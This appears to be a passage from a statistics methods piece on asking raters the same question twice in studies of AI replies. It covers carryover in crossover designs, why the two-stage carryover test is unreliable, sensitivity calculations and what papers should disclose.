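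A second rating can also measure how reliable the first one is, as long as raters see nothing new in between. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about them, collected 972 choices between pairs of replies and kept 821 of them, from 87 participants. Ten of the participants judged the same pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. When they had originally called one reply only "slightly better", they were not very consistent about which one they preferred. The researchers therefore tested their models only on pairs where participants had originally called one reply "much better", although ten people is a small group on which to base that decision.

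### Two conditions in random order

Statisticians have studied the choice between one measurement and two most closely in a different design, where each person goes through two conditions in random order. Liu and Zhang analysed it for political scientists in August 2026. In the dog dispute, raters could read a lenient AI reply and a neutral one, and score the man's fault after each. Both scores would follow an AI reply, so neither is a first rating in the sense used so far. The table uses invented figures and labels the average scores "first-period" and "second-period".

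| Order of the replies | First-period average | Second-period average |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient, then neutral | 5 | 6 |
| Neutral, then lenient | 7 | 5 |

In the first period, raters who read the lenient reply give ratings that average two points lower than those from raters who read the neutral one. Nobody has read the other reply yet and the order is random, so this is a valid post-only experiment, with an estimated effect of −2.

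In the second period, raters average 5 after reading the lenient reply and 6 after reading the neutral one, a difference of only −1. The raters who read the neutral reply second had read the lenient reply first, and it still lowers their ratings. Without that carryover, they would have averaged 7.

In general, if τ (tau) is the true effect and δ (delta) is the difference in average carryover between the two orders, the comparisons estimate

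- first period: τ
- second period: τ + δ
- both periods pooled: τ + δ/2

In the example, the neutral reply leaves no carryover and the lenient reply leaves a carryover of −1, so δ = 0 − (−1) = 1. The pooled estimate is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, which understates the effect by a quarter.

Pooling gives the right answer as long as carryover is the same on average in both orders, even if it isn't zero. If reading any reply made people a point more lenient the next time, the second-period averages would be 6 and 4, and the difference would still be −2.

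Pooling the periods gives a more precise estimate. In the experiment on "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", the pooled estimate had a standard error of 0.033 points, compared with 0.070 for the first period alone. An estimate from the first period alone would need more than four times as many people to be as precise.

### Why a carryover test can't settle the matter

Liu and Zhang show that a two-step procedure for getting this precision safely is unreliable. The researcher first tests for carryover by comparing the effects in the two periods, then pools them if they don't differ significantly and reports only the first period if they do.

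One problem is that the test misses a lot of carryover. It adds up each person's two scores and compares the totals between the two orders, so differences between harsh and lenient raters add noise that pooling removes. The welfare experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a treatment effect of 0.20 points, but a carryover difference had to reach 0.34 points to have the same chance, which is more than the treatment effect itself (0.28). Liu and Zhang also cite a worked example from 1980 in which a carryover test needed ten times as many people as a post-only test of the treatment.

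They then calculated how often the procedure's 95% confidence intervals would contain the true effect in an experiment like this one. The figure was 92.4% with no difference in carryover, but only 43.3% with a difference of 0.19 points. Their standard errors imply that the test would detect a difference of that size only about a third of the time. In the remaining cases, the researcher would report a pooled estimate off by 0.095 points on average, almost three times its standard error.

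Adding people can lower coverage before raising it. In another calculation, based on one of the experiments by Jordan and colleagues, coverage fell to about 37% as the sample grew and recovered only when the test was strong enough to reject pooling almost every time. Coverage would be even lower for a researcher who always pooled, because a larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong value.

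Researchers who collect ratings before and after an AI reply might average the two because the gap isn't significant. With 20 raters whose individual gaps have a standard deviation of 2 points, second ratings that were 0.8 points lower on average wouldn't differ significantly from the first at the 5% level. Averaging would still make the result 0.4 points lower than the first ratings alone.

### How drug trials abandoned the two-stage procedure

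The two-step procedure comes from medicine. In a *crossover trial*, each patient takes two treatments in random order. In 1965, James Grizzle proposed that statisticians test for carryover, usually at the 10% level because the test is weak, and use only the first period's data if they found it. According to the textbook chapter *Two-Period Cross-Over Designs with Residual Effects*, the two-period designs that Grizzle introduced were widely used in pharmaceutical studies until the early 1970s. The testing procedure was still in use in 1987, when the statistician Stephen Senn joined a drug company whose software ran the carryover test and picked the analysis automatically.

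In 1989 Peter Freeman examined the two-stage procedure as a whole instead of one test at a time, and found it misleading even when there was no carryover. Senn (2020), in *Testing Times*, illustrates the problem with 1,000 simulated trials of 24 patients each, with no carryover and no difference between the treatments. At the 5% level, about 50 trials should give a false positive. The pooled test gave 50 false positives and the first-period test gave 53, but the two-stage procedure gave 91.

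Almost all of the excess came from trials in which the procedure used the fallback. The carryover test was significant in 99 trials, and in 48 of those the first-period test was significant too. The two tests go wrong together because they share data. Suppose that, by chance, most of the harsh raters in the dog dispute read the neutral reply first. Their totals will be high, which can make the carryover test significant even when there is no carryover. The researcher then drops the second period and relies on the first-period comparison, which the same imbalance has distorted. The pooled estimate would have been safer because it compares each rater with themselves.

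Senn (2022), in *Do not resurrect the two-stage procedure*, complains that the procedure is still in use more than 30 years after Freeman criticized it.

Andrew Willan and Joseph Pater had already questioned the fallback itself in *Carryover and the two-period crossover clinical trial* (1986). They calculated how much carryover it would take to make a first-period comparison preferable, and concluded that the amount was often large and unlikely to occur. Willan, in *Using the maximum test statistic in the two-period crossover clinical trial*, gives the condition under which the pooled analysis has the better chance of detecting an effect:

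carryover / effect < 2 − √(2 × (1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the correlation between a person's two measurements. If ρ is 0.5, pooling is more powerful unless the carryover is at least as large as the effect. If ρ is 0.8, the carryover would have to be about 1.4 times as large as the effect. This is a strong reason to keep the second period if the researcher only wants to know whether there is an effect. It's a weaker reason if the researcher wants to estimate the effect's size, because a carryover of 0.4 times the effect makes the pooled estimate 20% too small.

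The handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, warns that first-period results are biased if a carryover test prompted the researcher to use them. But it allows reviewers to plan from the start to use only the first period if they have a sound reason, even though this discards more than half of the information. One group of reviewers did this for Alzheimer's disease, because patients decline during a trial and so begin the second treatment in a worse state than the first. Raters likewise can't unlearn a new fact about a quarrel, which is a reason to plan on using only first-period data when the replies contain different facts, whatever a carryover test shows.

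### How much carryover would overturn a result

Liu and Zhang recommend replacing the carryover test with a calculation of how much carryover it would take to change the conclusion. Since pooling adds δ/2 to the estimate, the researcher can subtract δ/2 for various values of δ and see when the result stops being significant. At the 5% level, the smallest such δ, as a multiple of the pooled estimate, is

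smallest δ / pooled estimate = 2 × (1 − 1.96/|t|)

where *t* is the pooled estimate divided by its standard error. If *t* is 6, this is 2 × (1 − 0.327), or 1.35. For example, a pooled estimate of −1.5 with a standard error of 0.25 has a *t* of −6. Carryover would have to differ between the two orders by about 2 points, in the same direction as the effect, before the result lost significance. Subtracting half of that difference leaves about −0.5, which is only just significant.

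In the eight papers that Liu and Zhang could analyse, the estimated δ averaged 0.35 times the pooled effect, ignoring direction. Removing significance would have taken a δ averaging 1.17 times the pooled effect. Only the smallest study, with 24 people, had an estimated δ above its own threshold (0.52 compared with 0.43). But its carryover ran against the effect, so pooling had probably made the effect look too small. Carryover ran against the effect in five of the eight papers.

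The calculation supports a claim about whether an effect exists and its direction, but it doesn't correct the size of the estimate, because nobody knows the true δ.

Liu and Zhang generally advise collecting the second period even when the gain in precision is uncertain, since it often costs little and the first period can still be analysed alone. They suggest reporting the pooled estimate if it is more precise and robust to plausible carryover, and the first-period estimate otherwise. But this still means choosing an estimate after seeing the data, which they criticise in the two-step procedure. Reporting both estimates, with one named in advance as the main result, avoids this problem.

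### Where the comparison with crossover trials breaks down

The first period of a crossover trial is useful on its own because participants receive different treatments in it. In most studies that ask for ratings before and after an AI text, however, everyone gives the first rating before reading the text. If the researcher then randomly assigns raters to read a lenient or a neutral reply, the two groups' first ratings should be about the same, and keeping only those ratings would leave no way to measure the replies' effect.

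Liu and Zhang put such designs in a separate category, which included 14 of the 33 papers they reviewed. Their concern about unequal carryover doesn't apply here because everyone has the same experience before random assignment. Answering first may still shrink the reply's effect, as it did in the surveys by Jordan and colleagues, but dropping the second rating can't fix that.

In these studies, the second rating is the outcome and the first is a *covariate*, a measurement used to account for existing differences between people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports a large set of experiments in which researchers compared people's attitudes after talking to a chatbot, adjusting for their attitudes beforehand to make the estimates more precise.

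Some researchers use the gap as the outcome instead. In the second experiment of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), the preregistered outcome was the change in belief after a conversation, and the analysis also adjusted for the initial belief. With that adjustment, it makes no difference whether the outcome is the gap or the second rating. If T shows which reply a rater read, the model

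R2 − R1 = a + b × T + c × R1

is the same as

R2 = a + b × T + (c + 1) × R1

and *b*, the estimated effect of the reply, doesn't change. Without the adjustment, the two outcomes can give different estimates, so the researcher has to choose between them in advance.

First ratings can also confirm that groups were alike before the exposure. In a study by Velez and colleagues, two groups used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, and one of them later had the openly persuasive chat. Just before that chat, the two groups' opinions differed by only 0.009 standard deviations, so the researchers could combine them into one larger comparison group for the stealth experiment.

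### Matching the rating to the target

The table shows which rating to report for four common targets. "Quality of the text" means how good raters find a reply before they learn who wrote it or how an AI judge assessed it. If the researcher wants to know how the reply compares with a rival, raters need to see both, so a rating given before the rival appears doesn't measure that comparison.

| Target | Rating to report | Use of the other rating |
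|---|---|---|
| Unaided opinion of a case | First rating, given before the AI text | Shows how far the text moves opinions, if a comparison group also answers twice |
| Quality of the text | First rating, given after reading the text and before any reveal | Shows whether the reveal changes the rating |
| Accuracy against a source | Rating given after seeing the source and before seeing anyone's verdict | A rating without the source shows which errors readers miss |
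| Persuasive effect of the text | Second rating, compared between randomly assigned groups | The first rating serves as a covariate |

### What a paper should disclose

Medical researchers have rules for reporting crossover trials. Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *CONSORT 2010 statement*, advise against testing for carryover and ask researchers to justify assuming that it is negligible. Researchers who ran the test anyway, and used only the first period because of the result, must report that they did so. Simmons and colleagues ask psychologists to list every variable they collected, and to report results with any excluded participants put back in and results without the covariates.

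For studies that ask raters the same question twice, a similar set of disclosures would include:

- the exact question and answer scale, and any difference between the two occasions
- what raters had seen before the first rating, including AI texts shown with earlier items
- whether raters knew that the question would come up again, and whether they could see or change their first answer
- how much time and material separated the two ratings
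- which rating is the main result, why it fits the target, and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the data
- the averages of both ratings, the spread of each and the correlation between them, separately for each group
- whether a comparison group answered twice without the exposure, and whether another group answered only afterwards
- how many raters gave a first rating but no second, and whether the main result includes them
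- results with and without exclusions and covariates
- every departure from the preregistered plan, with the reason for it
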